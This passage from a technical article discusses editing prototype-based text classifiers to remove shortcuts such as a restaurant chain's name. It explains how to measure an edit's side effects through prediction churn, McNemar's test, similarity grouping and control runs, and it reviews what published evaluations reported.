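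With a classifier of abusive messages, the same procedure made the bias worse, raising the gap in false positives from 0.232 to 0.303. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these features because they were relevant to abuse. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced the gap to 0.205, but F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. When one component of a model mixes a shortcut with a valid reason, disabling that component removes both.

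Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had less success with recurrent networks, the type of encoder that ProSeNet uses. People rated each feature from its word cloud, but on Yelp reviews, disabling features with middling ratings hurt the classifier more than disabling the top-rated ones, so the word clouds were a poor guide to what each feature did. Disabling 20 of the 30 features lowered F1 by less than 5%. If the features duplicate that much information, a shortcut is likely to survive the loss of any one of them.

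### Would ProtoPDebug work for text?

Bontempelli and colleagues say that iProto-Trex is prone to relapse because it has no forgetting term, and that adding one would be straightforward and would fix this. The term would be easy to add, but it is doubtful that it would prevent relapse when the prototypes are whole reviews. ProtoPNet encodes each small area of an image separately, so the vectors for a colored square represent little else. A whole review has a single vector, which combines the chain's name with everything else the customer wrote. Forbidding a complaint that names the chain would therefore also push prototypes away from similar complaints about other restaurants. It might not help to forbid only the name, because its vector may not be close to that of any review.

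Proto-Trex's four-token prototypes would suit the method better, since some would cover little more than the name. But each token's vector depends on the words around it, so an editor would probably have to forbid the name in several contexts. Projection could also undo the edit. Bontempelli and colleagues turned it off in their experiments after noticing that it tended to pull prototypes back toward the shortcut.

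A more direct remedy is to remove the pattern from the encoder's vectors. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a similar automated system for ordinary text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts, and the system tests whether removing each one from a text changes the prediction. It then removes the directions in the classifier's internal vectors that encode the confirmed shortcuts. In a prototype classifier, the software would have to remove these directions from the prototypes as well as the inputs. If the chain's name shifted every review in the same direction, removing that direction would make the happy customer's review equally far from the complaint with or without the name. It would also remove any valid information in that direction.

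Editors who know the chain's name can also replace it with a neutral word in every training review, fine-tune the model, and make the same replacement in every new input, so that the encoder never receives the name. The encoder could still identify the chain from mentions of its signature dish or its drive-through, so those words would also need replacing.

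## Testing how far an edit reached

Suppose an editor deletes the complaint prototype that names the unpopular restaurant chain, refits the output weights, and finds that test accuracy hasn't changed. That result doesn't show whether the model now classifies happy customers' reviews of the chain as positive, as intended, or whether reviews of other restaurants have changed class too. To find out, the editor can run the old and new models on the same inputs and compare their predictions one by one.

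*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compares language models' answers before and after software automatically rewrites their prompts. It counts corrections (answers that went from wrong to right) and new errors (right to wrong). The difference between the two counts is the net change, which is all that accuracy measures, and their sum is the churn. On 49 test questions about hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini got only one fewer right with the rewritten prompt, but it made 8 corrections and 9 new errors, so more than a third of the outcomes changed. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, churn was at least five times the net change. The same counts apply to prototype edits, but these figures don't predict the churn from such an edit because prompts work differently from prototypes.

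### The procedure

The test needs a copy of the old model, a labelled test set and some new examples.

1. Save the old model in full, including the encoder, the prototype texts and vectors, and the output weights. Run it on every test input and store the class probabilities and similarity scores.
2. Before making the edit, write down which inputs should change and in which direction. Happy reviews of the chain that the old model calls negative should become positive. Complaints about the chain should stay negative, and reviews of other restaurants should keep their class.
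3. Write or collect new examples of the intended pattern, along with near misses that resemble it but should keep their class.
4. Make the edit, update the model, and run it on the same inputs.
5. Count the corrections and new errors separately for each class, for the inputs that should have changed, and for those that shouldn't.
6. Group the inputs by their similarity to the edited prototype, and report how many changed in each group.
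7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the control runs described below.

Writing the list before the edit matters because almost any change can look intended afterwards. If a lukewarm review of the chain goes from negative to positive, the editor will be tempted to count it as a success.

The editor also shouldn't read the test inputs while choosing the edit. Mitra and Mahmud tried an extreme version of this mistake by giving their software the test questions as feedback. Accuracy on those questions was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they were withheld. Even in their ordinary runs, the average gain was 7.9 points on the questions used to select the prompt and only 5.2 points on unseen ones. Ming and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring ProSeNet's accuracy by reading neighbors from a validation set and keeping a separate test set. But their crowd questions came from the validation set, so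 the second round could have included reviews the researchers had read while editing.

The new examples are necessary because a test set may contain very few happy reviews of one chain. It helps to write each example twice, once with the chain's name and once with another restaurant's. If the two versions get clearly different probabilities, the name still affects the prediction. A good near miss is "I used to love this place, but the fries were cold again", which mixes praise and criticism of the chain and should stay negative.

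Sixty near misses are enough to detect a common side effect but not a rare one. If none of the 60 changes class, the true rate of changes among similar inputs could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. With 300, the upper limit falls to 1%. Both figures assume the examples are typical of real inputs. Invented sentences often aren't, so real reviews are better when the editor can find them.

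Measuring how many predictions changed doesn't require labels. An editor could run the original and edited models on 100,000 recent unlabelled reviews. If the predicted class changes for 300 of them, a person has to read only those 300 to sort the changes into corrections and new errors.

### Grouping the changes by similarity

The similarity scores in step 6 should come from the old encoder. Fine-tuning can move a review away from the edited prototype, and the new encoder's scores would then hide that the review had been close to it. For an added prototype, the editor can run the new text through the old encoder. For a revised prototype, the editor needs to group the reviews twice, once by similarity to the old text and once by similarity to the new text.

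The following table gives invented results for a ProSeNet-style model tested on 20,000 reviews. The last column comes from running the same fine-tuning without an edit.

| Similarity to the deleted prototype | Reviews | Changed class after the edit | Changed class without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 400 | 60 (15%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,600 | 80 (5%) | 16 (1%) |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) | 40 (1%) |
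| Below 0.01 | 14,000 | 210 (1.5%) | 70 (0.5%) |

Reviews close to the deleted prototype were ten times as likely to change as the most distant ones. However, the edit produced 278 more changes than the run without an edit, and 140 of these were among reviews with almost no resemblance to the prototype. A report should give both percentages and counts, because the percentages alone make this edit look local, and a small percentage of a very large group can be most of the damage.

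Fixed cut-offs work badly with cosine similarity because some encoders give nearly every pair of texts a score above 0.9. Ranking the inputs by similarity and dividing them into ten equal groups avoids this problem. The editor should also count inputs whose probability moved by more than a set amount, such as 0.1, because an edit can move thousands of reviews closer to the decision boundary without changing any of their classes. A second edit might then push them over it.

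### What a gain of 0.17 points could hide

In the main iProto-Trex comparison, the largest gain from an edit was 0.17 percentage points, from 93.64% to 93.81%. Friedrich and colleagues used 15% of a sample of 200,000 Yelp reviews for testing and excluded long reviews, so the test set had at most 30,000 reviews. On 30,000 reviews, 0.17 points is a net gain of 51 reviews.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is the standard way to judge a gain like this. Like the paired test for ProSeNet's crowd questions, it uses only the outcomes that changed. With b corrections and c new errors, the test statistic is

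z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual level. The same net gain of 51 can give very different results:

| Corrections | New errors | Share of predictions changed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.2% | 7.1 |
| 364 | 313 | 2.3% | 1.96 |
| 525 | 474 | 3.3% | 1.6 |
| 1,908 | 1,857 | 12.6% | 0.8 |

The published accuracies are equally consistent with all four rows. In the first row, the edit almost certainly improved the classifier and made no correct test prediction wrong. In the third, it changed nearly a thousand predictions, and the gain could easily be due to chance. The last row is the most extreme case possible, in which the edit corrected every old error but introduced new ones.

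The 0.17-point gain was also the best result among nine interactions, and the best of several results tends to look better than it is. A standard correction for nine comparisons raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to about 2.8. The gain would then be significant only if fewer than about 340 predictions had changed. The correction is a little too strict, because some of the interactions produced nearly identical models.

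All these counts are approximate because the published accuracies give the two classes equal weight. Suppose the test set had 6,000 negative reviews and 24,000 positive ones. A balanced gain of 0.17 points would mean about 20 more reviews classified correctly if only the results for negative reviews improved, and about 82 if only those for positive reviews did. If accuracy rose by 1 point on negative reviews and fell by 0.66 points on positive ones, the balanced gain would still be 0.17 points, but the model would get 98 more reviews wrong. Step 5 therefore counts each class separately.

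McNemar's test checks only whether accuracy changed. An edit that makes 500 corrections and 500 new errors has a z of 0, even though it changed 1,000 predictions. The editor should therefore report both counts, b and c, and treat z as a supplement.

### Four controls

The counts show what changed between two models, but some of those changes might have happened without the edit. Control runs help separate the edit's effect from other causes.

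The simplest control is to run the same update without the edit, keeping every other setting the same, to rule out extra training as the cause of a change. For ProSeNet, that means switching projection off and keeping the prototype texts fixed, as the software does after a real edit. iProto-Trex is the only text system known to have included this control, and its accuracy stayed at 93.64%. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that no predictions changed, but with a frozen encoder there is good reason to expect few changes, because refitting has a single best solution. If the original weights had already reached it, refitting would barely move them. Fine-tuning has no such guarantee, so the control is essential there.

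Another control makes the same kind of edit to a randomly chosen prototype, to test whether the result depends on which prototype the editor chose. The random prototype should belong to the same class and contribute about as much evidence on average, because deleting one with a tiny weight would change almost nothing. In a model with five negative prototypes, the editor can delete each of the other four in turn. In a larger model, 19 random deletions make a convenient comparison. If the chosen deletion were no better than a random one, it would correct more of the targeted reviews than all 19 only one time in twenty.

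Without this control, an editor can easily read too much into a large change. When Donnelly and colleagues removed an arbitrary prototype for the least auklet, a seabird, the weight of another least auklet prototype rose from 5.0 to 9.0. Some weights for the parakeet auklet, the runner-up species in their example, also changed slightly. An increase this large therefore doesn't show that the editor found an especially important prototype. They also removed random prototypes in their benchmarks, where they measured accuracy, speed and whether the removed prototypes stayed out of use. In their user study, however, they didn't compare the participants' choices with an equal number of random removals from the same model.

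Repeating the experiment with different random seeds, which determine things like the starting values and the order of the training examples, guards against a lucky or unlucky run. For each seed, the edited and unedited versions should start from the same saved model and see the examples in the same order, so that the edit is the only difference between them. Over five runs, the accuracy of the edited SBERT version of iProto-Trex varied by ±0.03 points, compared with ±0.16 for the unedited version. The edited runs may have varied less because they all started from the same trained model, although the paper doesn't specify this. Repeats like that would measure how stable the update is, but not whether the edit would help a model trained from scratch.

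Changing the seed of the refit hardly matters when the encoder is frozen, so resampling the training data is more informative. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trained models on different random samples of the same chemistry dataset and recorded which test predictions flipped. One extra model was enough to produce a useful ranking of the predictions most likely to flip. On all eight datasets, disagreement between models predicted flips better than a single model's uncertainty did. An editor could also train an extra model to mark the reviews whose class is unstable even without the edit. A class change in one of these reviews is weak evidence of a side effect, so changes in stable reviews deserve a closer look.

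In the last control, the editor adds "They offer a bad service" to the training data with the label "negative", instead of storing it as a prototype, and updates the model as usual. If this corrects the same reviews, the improvement came from the information in the sentence, and editing the prototypes was needed only to change the explanation. A single sentence among up to 140,000 training reviews would have almost no effect, so a fair comparison would give it extra weight and try several values. Bontempelli and colleagues did something similar when they gave ProtoPDebug and a competing method the same number of corrections, but they were comparing two kinds of feedback, neither of which was ordinary labelled data.

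All of these runs are quick if the encoder is frozen. Fine-tuning requires 20 training runs, one for each combination of five seeds and four versions of the model (the edit, no edit, a random edit and extra training data). An editor who can run only one control should choose the update without an edit, since every other comparison is hard to interpret without it.

### What the published tests measured

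The published evaluations cover explanations and overall accuracy much better than they cover side effects. In this table, "no" means the paper doesn't report such a result for its edits.

| System | Explanation quality | Overall accuracy | Targeted inputs | Untouched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | Crowd's agreement with the model's choice of prototype | Yes | No | No |
| ProtoSteer | Case studies with experts | Described as similar | Not checked for this table | Not checked for this table |
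| iProto-Trex | Researchers' own judgment, plus tests of what predictions depend on | Yes (balanced) | No | No |
| ProtoPDebug (images) | How much of each prototype's activation falls on relevant pixels | Yes, for planted squares and X-rays | Yes, for the five corrected species | No |
| Proto-RSet (images) | Number of prototypes still showing a colored square | Yes | No | Only as part of overall accuracy |
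| PRISM (language model) | No | Text quality only | Yes | Partly |

Accuracy on the whole test set combines targeted and untouched inputs, so it can't show how an edit affected each group. ProtoPDebug's experiment on natural backgrounds came close to separating them. Bontempelli and colleagues trained the classifier on 20 bird species, corrected the prototypes of five, and published results for those five. The other 15 species, which made up roughly three quarters of the test images, could have been used to check for side effects. For the X-rays, they published tables of right and wrong predictions before and after the corrections. These tables show that the totals became more balanced, but not which images were classified differently.

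The Proto-RSet study was even better suited to testing how far an edit reached, because only half of its 200 species had colored squares in their training images. Reporting accuracy separately for each half would have shown whether removing the squares' prototypes affected the species without squares, but Donnelly and colleagues reported only the change in accuracy over all 200.

Besides measuring accuracy, Friedrich and colleagues took film reviews in which people had marked the words that justified the label, deleted those words, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With SBERT, the average fall was 0.22 before the interactive edits and 0.21 after them. The edited model therefore relied on the marked words about as much as the original did, which is a good sign. But like accuracy, this is an average, and it could stay the same even if the model came to rely on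 the marked words more in some reviews and less in others.

PRISM has the most detailed before-and-after comparison. Its entry for untouched inputs is "partly" because Ley and colleagues tracked the texts that had no sexual content before suppression, but even those came from prompts designed to produce it. The researchers had already run the unedited model on seven standard benchmarks. Rerunning those benchmarks with suppression on and comparing the answers question by question would be an easy way to look for effects on ordinary text.

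The missing comparison would be even easier to make for iProto-Trex, because the code and the Yelp reviews are public. Anyone who retrained the model could store its predictions before and after each edit, then use one extra line of code to count b and c, the two numbers the paper does not give.
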